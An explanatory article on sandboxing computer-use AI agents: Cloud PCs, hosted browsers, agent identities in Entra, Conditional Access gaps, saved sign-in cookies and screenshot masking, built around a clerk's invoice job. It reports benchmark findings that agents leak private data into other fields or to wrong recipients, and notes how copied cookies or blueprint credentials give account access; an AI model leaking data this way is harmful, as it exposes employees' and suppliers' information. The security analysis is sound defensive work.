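There are few measurements of how well agents work on these machines, and the available ones come from companies that sell the service.

Microsoft's business operations team, which handles orders and agreements, uses Windows 365 for Agents to speed up high-volume transactions. Microsoft reports that the team cut its cost per transaction by 33% and improved process quality by 80%, but doesn't define "quality". The team measured these results itself with software that monitors each workflow. The figures cover a set of AI tools, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and software that analyses business processes, so they don't show how much the Cloud PCs contributed. Some of the gain probably came from simpler changes, such as sorting emails and attachments as soon as they arrive.

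Advania's *Giving an AI agent a real place to work* describes one job in more detail. Advania, an IT company, uses the service and also sells trials of it to customers. Its agent sets up new projects after a sale. A coordinator gives the agent a reference number in Teams, and the agent checks that the paperwork is complete, fetches the documents, and fills in the forms in Kantata, the company's project-management program. If something is missing or unclear, the agent stops and leaves the decision to a person.

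Each setup takes 15 minutes to an hour by hand, and there are three to six on a typical day. Advania puts the potential saving at up to seven hours a day, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. They give a range from 45 minutes (three 15-minute setups) to six hours (six one-hour setups).

Advania calls these early findings and targets. It plans to withhold final figures for time saved, completion rate and cost per successful run until it has signed off its tests and live data. It will also measure how often a person has to step in, which could decide whether the agent is worth having. A Cloud PC in the UK costs $0.52 an hour, so even a slow agent is cheap to run, but a coordinator who has to check every form it fills in may not save much time.

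## How do hosted browsers for agents work?

If the clerk's accounting program is a website, the agent needs only a browser, not a whole Windows desktop, to enter the forty invoices. Several companies now run browsers for agents on their own servers.

A hosted browser has four main parts. The browser is usually Chrome or Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It runs inside a container (a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the server) or a micro-VM (a small virtual machine with its own operating system). A control connection carries commands from the agent's program to the browser and returns screenshots and page content. A live view lets a person watch the page and, if necessary, take over from the agent.

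The AI model usually runs elsewhere, as it does when the agent works on a laptop or a Cloud PC.

### One session on AgentCore Browser

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers AgentCore Browser to developers who build their own agents. According to AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser*, a run goes roughly like this:

1. The developer picks AWS's ready-made browser or creates a custom one, which can have its own network settings, browser policies and session recording.
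2. The developer's program starts a session. It can set a time limit and a window size, which is 1,456 by 819 pixels by default. AWS returns a session number and two addresses, one for the control connection and one for the live view.
3. The agent opens pages, fills in forms and takes screenshots through the control connection. A separate streaming server sends the live view to anyone watching.
4. The program stops the session, or the time limit does. AWS then shuts down the micro-VM and clears its memory.

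Each session runs in a micro-VM with its own processor share, memory and file system. AWS says this "guarantees" that one user's session cannot access another's data. One browser configuration can run up to 500 sessions at once, so a cautious developer could give each of the forty invoices its own session. No invoice would then share a browser with a malicious one, but every session would still need a way to sign in to the accounting website.

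The micro-VM isolates the session from other customers and from the clerk's PC, but it doesn't limit what the browser can open on the web.

AWS's main guide gives a default session limit of 15 minutes, but *StartBrowserSession*, AWS's technical reference for the start command, gives one hour. Both set the maximum at eight hours. The session ends when the time is up even if the agent is busy, whereas Windows 365 for Agents reclaims a machine only after 30 minutes without activity. At three minutes per invoice, a 15-minute session would end after the fifth invoice. The developer should therefore set the limit explicitly. Keeping a list of finished invoices outside the browser would also help, so that a restarted agent doesn't enter the same invoice twice.

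### How the agent gives commands

An agent can control AgentCore Browser in two ways. The usual one is the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a set of commands for operating Chrome from another program. With it, the agent's program can open a web address, click a particular button or read the text of a page without taking a screenshot.

The live view may not show everything the agent receives. One of AWS's code samples requests a screenshot that can extend beyond the visible part of the page. A supervisor watching the live view might see only the top of a supplier list while the agent receives the whole list.

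The alternative is to send mouse clicks and keystrokes to the operating system under the browser. AWS provides this for things the browser protocol can't handle, such as print dialogs, file-upload windows and pop-up alerts that block the page. Screenshots taken this way show the hosted machine's whole desktop, which contains none of the clerk's windows.

The operating-system commands have two quirks that could cause problems with an invoice. The typing command skips any character outside basic English text, so "Müller" would become "Mller" and a euro sign would disappear. If the agent asks for a key that the service doesn't recognise, the service reports success without pressing anything. An agent that relied on this report could treat an open form as submitted, so it should check the next screenshot.

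Some websites may eventually make much of this clicking unnecessary. Cloudflare (2026), a company that delivers and protects websites, has added support for WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools that an agent can call directly. An accounting website could offer an "add invoice" tool. The agent would then send the supplier, date and amount in one request, without taking screenshots of the form.

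### What the other products offer

OpenAI has replaced its hosted browser product twice. The first, Operator, worked through a remote browser. In July 2025, OpenAI combined that browser with its research tool and a command line to make ChatGPT agent, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, and its old help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks.

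The current version is the "cloud browser" in ChatGPT Work. It is for employees and other ordinary users, while AgentCore is for developers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it comes with paid plans other than Go, the cheapest, and ChatGPT decides when to use it. The user can close the laptop while it works. By default, it asks for permission before opening a new website. OpenAI's examples of suitable tasks include reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software, which is close to the clerk's job.

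Browserbase rents browsers to developers. Each session starts with an empty browser profile unless the developer chooses otherwise. The developer can embed the live view in the company's own software, so the clerk could watch the agent from a page that also lists the invoices. Browserbase reports, with some surprise, that customers like watching the browser more than any other feature.

Cloudflare renamed its Browser Rendering service Browser Run in April 2026. It also raised the number of browsers a customer can run at once from 30 to 120. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026) describes a new live view that shows the page along with its underlying code and network requests. An agent that gets stuck, perhaps at a login page, can hand control to a person.

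More recently, Cloudflare has let several programs connect to the same running browser, which saves the time needed to start new ones. Sharing a browser makes the jobs less separate. Each program can keep its own cookies, much as a private browsing window does, but they all depend on one browser. It seems sensible to share a browser only between jobs that could safely see each other's data, and not, for example, between invoicing and payroll.

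### Agents in the employee's own browser

Other products put the agent in a browser on the employee's PC. In October 2026 ChatGPT became able to control tabs the user already has open in Chrome. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that ChatGPT's Work mode can fill in forms, send messages and download files in those tabs, while the ordinary Chat mode only reads them.

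The clerk is already signed in to the accounting website, so the agent can start at once, but the clerk's personal email is open in the next tab.

OpenAI also had its own browser, Atlas, with a built-in agent. *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew it in July 2026, after ten months. According to OpenAI, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other apps and the file system. These rules protected the user's PC but did much less to protect their online accounts, because the agent could work on websites where the user was signed in. Users who didn't want this could choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored existing cookies.

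A browser can also run on the employee's PC without using the employee's profile, the folder where a browser keeps cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser of this kind. For tasks that need the user's existing sign-ins and open tabs, OpenAI instead recommends its Chrome extension, which uses the normal Chrome profile.

Much of the privacy that people might credit to the cloud therefore comes from the separate profile. Moving the browser to another machine also adds some protection. Code from a malicious page runs on the provider's server instead of the clerk's laptop, and a screenshot of the whole desktop can't include the payroll message or the customer file.

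OpenAI's cloud browser doesn't use the open tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies, extensions or sign-ins from the user's own browser. If the clerk's agent opened the email or accounting website there for the first time, it would see a login page. At this point the agent could reach little except the public web, so it couldn't enter any invoices.

### Saved profiles bring the accounts back

Someone has to sign in to the accounting website before the agent can work there. After the sign-in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The website recognises the cookie and doesn't ask for the password again.

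Anyone who copies a cookie like this may be able to get into the account without the password or the second factor, such as a code from a phone, as the technology site Notebookcheck points out in its coverage of OpenAI's cloud browser.

In a temporary session, the sign-in cookie is deleted with the browser, so somebody must sign in again next time. This is tedious if the agent works every day and impractical if it runs hundreds of sessions, so providers offer to save the signed-in state. AWS gives this reason for adding browser profiles in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026), and says they cut session set-up from minutes to tens of seconds.

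In the AWS version, the developer would create an empty profile and start a session. The clerk would sign in to the accounting website through the live view, and the developer's program would save the session to the profile. The next morning, the program would start a new session with that profile, and the agent would already be signed in.

The providers differ in how much they save and for how long:

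| | What it keeps | When it saves | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS browser profile | Cookies and local storage, which is other data that websites leave in the browser | Only when the developer's program requests it | Until someone deletes the profile, though cookies in it can expire sooner |
| OpenAI cloud browser | Cookies, browser data and signed-in sessions | Automatically | Until the sign-in expires or the user clears it |
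| Browserbase Context | The entire browser profile | When the developer turns saving on for a session | Indefinitely, though a website can demand a new login |

OpenAI's version probably needs the most attention from ordinary users because it saves sign-ins by default. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the service saves sign-in cookies but not the username and password. This protects the password, but the agent can still open the account. If a clerk signs in for one task on Monday, the agent can still use that account for another task on Thursday, when the clerk may have forgotten about signing in.

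A saved profile gives the agent back much of the access it lost by moving to a hosted browser. After the clerk signs in to the accounting website, the agent can open anything there that the clerk's account can, which may include customer records and suppliers' bank details as well as the invoice form. AWS destroys the micro-VM after every session, but the profile and its access to the account remain.

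The agent can gain even wider access if the clerk checks personal email in the same session before the program saves it. The profile will then contain the email cookie too, and every later session may start signed in to both the email and accounting accounts. The clerk should sign in only to the accounting website, and the company should keep a separate profile for each job.

The company also has to control who can load the profile. AWS's *Using browser profiles* warns that profiles may contain authentication cookies and tells customers to restrict access to them. H Company, which also provides computer-use agents, lets any agent in a customer's organisation load any of the organisation's profiles. A marketing agent could therefore start a session signed in to the accounting website, even if nobody meant to give it access.

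Browserbase lets a developer reuse a saved login in later sessions without those sessions writing anything back, as its *How to keep a browser automation logged in across runs* explains. If the agent picks up an unwanted cookie or signs in to another site during one session, the next session won't inherit it. On AWS, a developer can get a similar result by saving the profile once and never saving it again. Each new save overwrites the old one, so two sessions that save to the same profile can erase each other's changes.

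An employee can also skip the new sign-in by copying cookies from their own computer. Browserbase's *Cookie Sync*, an add-on for AI agents, exports them from the local Chrome browser into a hosted one. It can limit the copy to particular websites, and anyone using it should set that limit, because copying everything would give the agent the personal email and banking sign-ins that the separate browser had kept from it.

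### Websites that turn agents away

A website that works in the clerk's browser may not work in a hosted one. OpenAI warns users about this and suggests trying another website or opening the page in their own browser. Switching websites may be fine for finding a restaurant, but not when a company needs to reach its own account on a particular site.

Many websites try to keep automated visitors out because some steal data, test stolen passwords or buy up tickets. Sites can't easily tell a useful agent from a harmful one, and may slow the visitor down, block it or present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. For agents that get stuck at CAPTCHAs, AWS's troubleshooting advice recommends using a separate search tool instead of sending the hosted browser to search engines, and letting a person solve the remaining puzzles through the live view.

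An agent's network address can also cause problems. According to AWS, healthcare and financial websites often check that a visitor keeps the same address throughout a session. The addresses of AWS's hosted browsers change, so these sites may ask the agent to sign in repeatedly. Other services accept visitors only from addresses on an approved list.

A company can fix this by sending the browser's traffic through a proxy, a server that passes requests on and gives them all the same address. The company must run the proxy itself or get one from another supplier. This may be worthwhile for a bank or supplier website that the agent uses every day, but a lot of work for an occasional visit.

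### Signed requests

Providers have also started to identify their agents to websites openly. The method, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures and works like this:

1. The provider publishes a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. The hosted browser signs each web request with a matching private key and adds a note of where to find the public one.
3. The website's bot-control service fetches the public key and checks the signature.
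4. The website applies its owner's rules. The owner can block all automated visitors, admit only signed ones, or admit them to certain parts of the site.

The signature is much harder to fake than the name a browser reports, which any program can copy. But it proves only which service sent the request, so a website that admits signed traffic from AgentCore can't tell from the signature alone who is using the agent or whether they are honest.

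AWS offers signing as a preview feature, which the developer has to turn on when creating a custom browser. Signing works with websites protected by Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN Security or DataDome, though a website's owner may still refuse the agent. AWS's signing depends on an extension in the browser's original window, so the signatures stop if the agent's program creates a separate browsing context. A website that had admitted the agent may then block it.

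OpenAI's cloud browser routinely signs its requests. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel can recognise them, according to OpenAI's guide for website owners, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Vercel needs no extra configuration, but on Cloudflare, owners who want to admit the browser must create a rule and search for "ChatGPT Operator". That is the name of a product OpenAI retired two versions ago.

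If the accounting website belongs to an outside supplier, the clerk's employer can't change these rules, but it can ask the supplier to admit the agent or ask whether it offers a direct connection for software. The best way to find out whether a hosted browser will work is to try it on the websites the job requires, preferably over several days, because bot controls can react to repeated visits.

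### Internal websites and desktop programs

Like Microsoft's, a hosted browser that connects only to the public internet can't open websites on a company's private network.

AWS (2025) announced in September that AgentCore Browser could connect to a customer's Virtual Private Cloud, a private network inside AWS, without sending that traffic over the internet. This suits a company whose accounting website already runs on that network. If the website's server is in the company's own building, the company also needs to connect the building to its private network on AWS.

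A company can also route the browser through its own proxy to reach internal pages. AgentCore's browser can sign in to the proxy with a username and password, or the proxy can recognise the browser's address. The browser doesn't support Kerberos or NTLM, two sign-in methods common on Windows office networks, so an existing company proxy may need changes. The setting directs traffic to the proxy but doesn't guarantee that all of it goes through.

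Hosted browsers can also have trouble with the certificates of internal websites. A browser uses certificates to check that it has reached the right site, and companies often issue their own for internal use. Office PCs already trust these certificates, but a hosted browser at first trusts only those from public issuers. An administrator has to supply the company's root certificate, which is used to verify the others, when creating the browser or starting a session.

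Each of these connections lets the agent reach more systems. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* describes access to databases, internal software and company data stores. The administrator should limit this access to what the job requires, as with a Cloud PC's connection to the company's own servers.

A hosted browser also can't run ordinary Windows programs. AgentCore's browser is Chromium running on Linux. Developers can add extensions, but these only change how the browser works.

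The hosted browser also can't open the forty PDFs, because they are in a folder on the clerk's laptop. The clerk could upload them to a website that the agent can use, preferably to a folder with nothing else in it. If the invoices arrive by email, the clerk could instead sign the agent in to the mailbox, but then the agent could read the other messages too.

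## Whose account does the isolated agent use?

The mailbox is one case of a wider problem: wherever the desktop runs, an agent signed in as the clerk has the clerk's access.

In Copilot Studio's pools of Cloud PCs, for example, an agent has to sign in to the machine as a user in Entra, the company's identity service, and that user must own the agent's connection to the pool, according to Microsoft's *Use Cloud PC pool for computer use runs (preview)*. Windows then passes the sign-in to other company services (single sign-on). If the clerk owns the connection, the agent starts on a clean machine with none of the clerk's windows open, but it can open the clerk's email and SharePoint files without another password.

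Researcher with Computer Use has a similar gap. Its virtual machine is cut off from the company's internal network and the user's device, according to a Microsoft description quoted in Topedia's *Researcher Agent with Computer Use* (2025). But users can switch on a "Work" source that lets the agent use their emails, chats and files. Administrators can disable this switch, according to Microsoft's *Researcher with Computer Use admin configuration*.

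### Acting as the clerk

Delegated access means that the agent acts as the employee. Microsoft calls this the most common pattern, and for an agent that connects to a service directly, without a desktop, it works like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the agent's application. Entra issues a token, a digital pass that names one user and one service.
2. The agent wants to read the clerk's email, but this token works only for the application. It asks Entra to exchange it for one that works for the mailbox.
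3. Entra checks the company's access rules again before issuing the new token.
4. The mailbox accepts the token, which represents the clerk but also identifies the agent that is calling.

A company can keep an agent's access fairly narrow, for example by letting it read email but not files. Access through a desktop is much broader, because once Windows has signed in the clerk, single sign-on works for any connected program the agent opens.

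By default, a Copilot Studio agent runs with the credentials of whoever built it, so it can have more access than the person using it. Microsoft warns that anyone who uses a shared agent can act with the builder's access on the machine the agent uses. If a finance manager builds the invoice agent and shares it with the clerk, the clerk could ask it to open salary files that only the manager may see. The other setting uses the credentials of the person talking to the agent, who then needs access to the machine.

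Delegated access has advantages. The company doesn't have to set up a new account, and the agent normally can't do more than the employee it acts for. When that employee leaves and the company closes the account, the agent's access should end too.

### An identity of its own

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity with fewer permissions, much as the Windows agent workspace gives it a local account. For the invoice agent, the setup in Entra would go roughly as follows:

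1. A developer creates a blueprint, which is a template for one or more agents. It holds the credentials that they use to prove who they are.
2. The developer uses the blueprint to create an agent identity, which holds the permissions of this particular agent.
3. Some systems, such as Exchange email and Teams, accept only user accounts. If the agent needs one of these, the developer also creates an agent's user account. The blueprint needs special permission to do this, and the account stays tied to that one agent identity for good.
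4. An administrator adds the account to a group that can open the invoice folder, and gives it any licences it needs.

The user account has no password or passkey that a person could enter or an attacker could phish. It can sign in only by presenting a token that Microsoft Entra has issued to its parent identity. It can't hold privileged administrator roles. It starts with roughly the permissions of a guest, except that it can list more of the company's users and groups.

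The credentials on the blueprint are more exposed. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that an attacker who compromises them may affect every agent identity under that blueprint. Microsoft advises separate blueprints for agents run by different teams or on different platforms. Agents also inherit any permissions a company grants to their blueprint, so the company should grant access to the invoice folder only to the invoice agent.

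When this agent starts a job on a Cloud PC, Entra issues the agent's tokens and checks the agent and the machine against the company's rules. The tokens are cryptographically bound to that machine, so a thief who copied one couldn't use it on another computer. Single sign-on then works as it does for an employee, but only for resources the agent's account is allowed to open. Microsoft says no credentials remain after the reset at the end of the job.

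Microsoft also states that agents on these machines "never reuse or impersonate user credentials". This seems to conflict with Copilot Studio's pools, which in April 2026 still signed in as the connection's owner, and with the developer interface, which uses a person's identity by default. The statement may apply only to agents that a company manages through Agent 365. A company can check which account an agent uses by running a test job and looking at the account name in Copilot Studio's log, which records the user context of each run.

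### Blocking an agent

Conditional Access is the part of Entra that decides whether to issue a token. It applies if-then rules, such as "if Entra rates this agent as high risk, block it".

Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent if a company has written no rules for agents. It is safer to block all agents except the approved ones. Microsoft recommends starting such a policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking anything.

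A rule that requires a machine to meet the company's security settings works for agents on Cloud PCs. An agent that runs directly on a provider's servers has no device to check, so the same rule would lock it out permanently.

The rules have several gaps that an administrator could easily miss:

- A policy for "all users" leaves out agents' user accounts.
- A policy for an agent identity, or for its blueprint, doesn't cover the user account paired with it. An invoice agent that uses both needs a policy for each.
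- An administrator can't include or exclude agents' user accounts by group.
- Under delegated access the token belongs to the clerk, so the policy has to name the clerk or a group the clerk is in. A policy for agent identities won't apply.
- Conditional Access protects only services that use Entra. An agent with an API key, a secret code that gives software direct access to a service, bypasses it completely. So would an accounting website with its own usernames and passwords.

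Conditional Access for agents also costs extra. Microsoft had said it would soon require an Agent 365 licence, and from August it listed the licence as a prerequisite, according to the change record *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026).

### Telling the agent from the clerk

If an agent works on a desktop signed in as a clerk, the accounting program will probably show only the clerk's name beside any change the agent makes. If a supplier's bank details change and nobody remembers doing it, the company would have to compare the time of the change with the agent's run log to find out whether the agent made it.

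Separate identities solve this in Entra's sign-in log, but not in every Microsoft log. The activity log for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, records an agent identity as an application and an agent's user account as an ordinary user. According to Microsoft, an investigator has to match these entries with the sign-in log to find out which users were agents.

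### What a company can use now

Agent identities, Conditional Access rules for them and Windows 365 for Agents are in use. Copilot Studio's computer-use tool left preview in May (Digital Applied, 2026), but its Cloud PC pools and hosted browser were still in preview in June.

Several newer controls were in preview in November. One continuously rates each agent's risk. Another gives an agent a permission only while the agent needs it, and Microsoft (2026) is adding this control to the system it already offers for human administrators. The Conditional Access setting that limits a rule to agents on managed machines was also in preview.

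Microsoft is extending Entra identities to agents from other companies, including those on Amazon's AgentCore, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) expects to finish in December. Entra identities will help companies keep track of these agents and revoke their access to Entra services. An outside accounting website that doesn't use Entra will still identify the agent only by the username it signs in with.

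### Forty invoices, two accounts

The table compares what the agent could open in a typical office.

| | Signed in as the clerk | With its own invoice account |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Wherever the clerk keeps them | One shared folder |
| Email | The clerk's whole mailbox | None, or a mailbox that receives only invoices |
| Shared drives | Every folder the clerk can open, including customer files | The invoice folder, plus any folder open to all staff |
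| Accounting program | Everything the clerk can do, perhaps including changes to suppliers' bank details | Entering new invoices, if the program can limit a user to that |
| Other company websites | All those that accept the clerk's sign-in | Those an administrator has assigned |
| Staff directory | Whatever the clerk can look up | Lists of users and groups |

In both columns, the agent needs only the PDFs and the invoice form for the job. Everything else in the clerk's column is access it doesn't need.

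The right-hand column takes some work to achieve. An older accounting program may offer only "user" and "administrator", so the agent gets all the rights of an ordinary user. Entra can also add accounts to groups automatically by rule, including agents' user accounts. If one rule admits every account in the finance department, Entra might add the invoice agent to the group without anyone deciding that it should be there.

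The intended uses Microsoft lists for Copilot Studio's computer-use tool do not include making financial transactions, so it makes sense to give the invoice account permission to enter bills but not to approve payments. A person can approve the payments at the end of the day.

### Getting a password into the workspace

If the accounting program accepts Entra sign-ins, the agent's own account needs no password. For the many programs that don't, someone has to supply a username and password to the isolated machine, preferably without showing them to the model.

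The clerk can type them during a takeover, which Windows 365 for Agents, AgentCore Browser and OpenAI's cloud browser all allow.

OpenAI added a separate sign-in form to its cloud browser on 25 August 2026. The browser pauses at a login page, and a second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the address before filling in the form, which sends the username and password straight to the remote browser. According to OpenAI, the model that does the task can't see them.

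A third method suits an agent that works unattended at night. In Copilot Studio, the agent's builder saves a username and password for a particular website or program. Microsoft keeps the password in encrypted storage, or the company using the agent keeps it in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. When a matching login prompt appears, Copilot Studio fills in the credentials. TechDefused's *Microsoft says its Copilot Studio supports AI agents with security and scale* reports that Microsoft says it never exposes the credentials to the AI model.

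This should also help against fake login pages, because a page whose address doesn't match won't get the password. The builder can weaken that check by entering a wildcard that covers every subdomain of a site. The method works on all websites and most Windows programs, but may fail with programs written in Java or shown through Citrix. A company with an old accounting program should therefore test it first.

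Finally, the browser may still have a cookie from an earlier sign-in, as with the saved profiles that hosted browsers offer.

| Method | Does the model see the password? | What stays signed in? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | It could, if the product keeps taking screenshots | The website, until the cookie expires or the workspace resets; longer if the browser saves its profile |
| OpenAI's sign-in form | No | The website, for later tasks too, until the sign-in expires or the user clears it |
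| Copilot Studio's stored credentials | No, according to Microsoft | On a pooled Cloud PC, nothing after the reset; on a company's own machine, possibly the website |
| Saved cookie | No, since nobody enters one | The website, until the cookie expires or someone deletes it |

As with a saved profile, hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent can do in the account. To end a session in OpenAI's cloud browser, users have to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

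### Do the screenshots stop during a takeover?

OpenAI said it did not capture screenshots while the user controlled the browser in ChatGPT agent, a product it has since withdrawn. Its instructions for the current cloud browser describe how to take over but don't repeat this promise, so users should enter passwords in the sign-in form where they can.

The most direct statement about Microsoft comes from a user's blog post, *Researcher Agent with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (futurework.blog, 2025), which reported that Researcher takes no screenshots while a person is in control. Microsoft promises that Researcher asks before signing in and discards the session afterwards, but its support page doesn't mention screenshots during a takeover. One blogger's account from a year ago is weak evidence, and it covers only Researcher, not everything that runs on Windows 365 for Agents.

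On AWS's AgentCore, the developer's own program requests the screenshots, so the developer should have it stop requesting them when a person takes over.

Session recording is a separate risk because it may capture passwords. If the developer turns it on, AWS stores the recording in the customer's own storage. AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)* lists web requests and responses among the recording's contents, and a login page sends the password in a web request. It is unclear whether AWS removes passwords from recordings or pauses recording during a takeover. A developer can check by signing in to a test account with a made-up password and then searching the recording for it.

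Even where capture stops, it resumes when the person hands back control. If the clerk does so with a security code still on the screen, the next screenshot will show the code.

### More accounts to look after

The main objection to separate identities is that somebody has to maintain them. A company with 200 agents could have 200 more identities, each with permissions that may be out of date a year after someone sets them up. Companies have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. Microsoft itself warns about "agent sprawl" and quotes a practitioner who says that companies that don't manage access for humans today will struggle to do it for agents.

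Microsoft's reply is partly that companies need fewer identities than they might think. Forty copies of the invoice agent running at once can share one identity. Microsoft's design guide advises against creating a separate identity for each copy, document or meeting, because that adds work without improving security. A policy on a blueprint covers all its agent identities, including future ones, and administrators can label agents by department and write one rule for each label.

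A company could also create an ordinary user account called "Invoices" for the agent. Microsoft advises against this because it designed those accounts for people. An ordinary account also has a password that someone must store and change.

The stronger argument for giving the invoice agent its own identity is that an administrator can block it if the agent starts behaving oddly, while the clerk carries on working. If the agent uses the clerk's account, blocking that account stops the clerk too. In November, Microsoft announced controls for restricting a risky agent while preserving the employee's access, which suggests that customers had run into this problem.

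Delegated access is probably good enough for a job that a clerk runs twice a year and watches from start to finish. A separate account is worth setting up for an agent that enters invoices every night, since the setup happens once and without it the agent would run every night with access it doesn't need. Anyone who can give that agent instructions can also use its permissions, so the company has to control who may run it as well as what it can open.

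## What can the isolated agent still see, and who receives the images?

An isolated agent can't see the clerk's other windows, but it can see whatever the accounting program displays, and the AI model still receives images of that display.

The table compares four places where the agent could process the forty invoices. It assumes that the separate session is Microsoft's agent workspace, that the Cloud PC and the hosted browser start clean, and that the agent has its own account everywhere except in the clerk's session.

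| Can the agent see... | Clerk's own session | Separate Windows session | Cloud PC | Hosted browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payroll message | Yes, while the chat window is visible | Not normally | No | No |
| The clerk's open tabs | Yes, and it can switch between them | Not normally | No | No |
| Shared folders | All those the clerk can open | The six personal folders if the clerk allows it, plus any open to every account on the PC | Company folders that its account can open | None, unless a website gives access to them |
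| The clipboard | The clerk's | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Other records in the invoice system | All those its login can open | All those its login can open | All those its login can open | All those its login can open |
| Notifications | The clerk's | Those from programs in its own session | Those from programs on the Cloud PC | Those that websites show in the browser |

The row for other invoice records is the same in every column because the login determines which records the accounting program shows, wherever the agent's screen is.

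The table's clipboard and notification entries for the separate session are less certain than the rest, because Microsoft's support page for the agent workspace doesn't cover either one. They assume the workspace behaves like an ordinary Windows session. An administrator can check the clipboard by copying a word on the clerk's desktop and trying to paste it in the workspace.

The Cloud PC column changes if the agent signs in as the clerk. If it then opens Teams to look for an invoice from a colleague, the payroll message could appear on its screen, in the chat list or as a notification, even though the agent isn't using the clerk's laptop.

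Some agents also run on a Cloud PC without being isolated from the employee. Microsoft Mechanics' *Windows 365* shows an agent called Microsoft Scout working on the employee's own Cloud PC with the employee's identity, files and apps. In the demonstration, Scout finds a report in the Downloads folder, summarises it and drafts an email with the report attached. Scout belongs in the table's first column.

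### One invoice, many records

Business programs usually show many records at once. An accounting program might show the invoice form alongside the last twenty invoices and the company's bank balance. If the agent types "M" in the supplier field, a menu may list every supplier whose name starts with M. The PDF probably also contains a contact person's name, a phone number and bank details, whether or not the form asks for them.

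All of this appears in the same image as the supplier, date and amount. An agent entering one invoice could therefore send the model twenty other suppliers' amounts without opening their records.

*PriMobiBench* (2026) sorted the private information in phone agents' screenshots by whether the task needed it. Sensitive items that the task didn't need made up about 24.8% of the private information, and sensitive items that it did need made up about 19.7%. Even a perfect filter for unneeded data would leave the needed items in the screenshots. An office program with long tables could easily show a higher proportion of unneeded items than a phone app, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

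The agent may also do something with what it sees. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested whether agents keep information from one part of a user's life out of another where it doesn't belong. They gave 15 leading agents tasks in personal applications such as email, calendars and to-do lists, and looked for three kinds of mistake:

- **Taking in neighbouring items.** The agent includes something it shouldn't because it sits next to the target on the screen. An invoice agent might copy a payment note from the row below.
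- **Sharing too much when the request is vague.** If the clerk asks for "an update for the supplier", the agent might send the whole payment history.
- **Choosing the wrong recipient.** The agent sends suitable content to someone who shouldn't have it, such as one supplier's prices to another supplier.

Twelve of the 15 agents leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leakage was 67.9%. The same failures occurred when the agents carried out the whole task in a working environment. Goel and Gurevych designed the scenarios to provoke these mistakes, so agents should make far fewer during an ordinary day of invoice entry. But a separate desktop probably wouldn't have helped much, since the agents took the information from applications they needed for the task.

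An agent that can only fill in an invoice form has fewer ways to pass on information than one that can also send email, but it still has some. Many invoice forms have a notes field, and in some programs the supplier can read it.

A company could test this before using the agent on real invoices. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) describes a method that would also work well here. The researchers defined acceptable data handling for each task, then built apps that record everything the agent types into a form. They scored finishing the task separately from finishing it without crossing a privacy boundary. An employer could do the same with a test copy of the accounting program and compare each field with the invoice. If the employer checked only that the invoice was saved, it would miss a note the agent shouldn't have added.

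The same study also tests whether an agent that is allowed to remember things between sessions later uses a saved preference. Such memory is useful, but it can also keep business data. If an agent's application remembers a supplier's payment terms, resetting the Cloud PC probably won't remove them, because the memory may be stored elsewhere.

### What masking costs

Shen and colleagues' phone filter greatly reduced exposure, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Other researchers have found much the same trade-off, and its severity depends on how the filter selects what to hide.

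Masking large areas of the screen is the simplest approach, but it harms agents' performance the most. In *PriMobiBench*, it typically cut action consistency (roughly, how often an agent still chooses the right next step) by about 27–34%. Masking individual buttons, labels and fields did far less harm and provided most of the privacy gain. Leaving the elements needed for the task unmasked improved performance further, with a slight loss of privacy. One agent, GUI-Owl-7B, then had an action consistency of 0.807.

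For an agent that has to complete dozens of steps, 0.807 is still rather low. The agent can often see the result of a wrong click and try again, but in an accounting program the click might already have saved something.

Wang and colleagues report a related experiment with the phone agent Mobile-Agent-v3. Masking private information at any level of risk affected task completion, and masking medium-risk information affected it most. When the researchers let the agent see the private information it needed and masked the rest, it succeeded more often, but still less often than with everything visible. They attribute the gap largely to the detector, which missed some private items and masked harmless ones that the agent needed.

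They also describe replacing essential private values with realistic fake ones. This might work for a task such as finding the right button on a page of personal details. It's awkward for invoices, because if the filter changes €1,840 to €2,315 in the image, the agent will type €2,315 into the form. Another program would have to put the real amount back before the agent submits the form, and a mistake there would produce a wrong payment.

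It also matters where a filter runs, because if it sends the raw screenshot to a cloud model to decide what to hide, the private information has already left. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the decision on a device or server that the user or organisation controls. The system uses the screen's contents and stored rules for that user and task to decide whether to let the image through, mask part of it, or ask the user. It can also turn the user's corrections into new rules, which it tests before use. The researchers tried this learning process in five designed scenarios.

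In their experiments, simpler methods tended to mask too much, expose the raw screenshot or ask for confirmation too often. For example, a clerk who had to approve five images for each of forty invoices would make 200 decisions, and typing in the invoices might be quicker.

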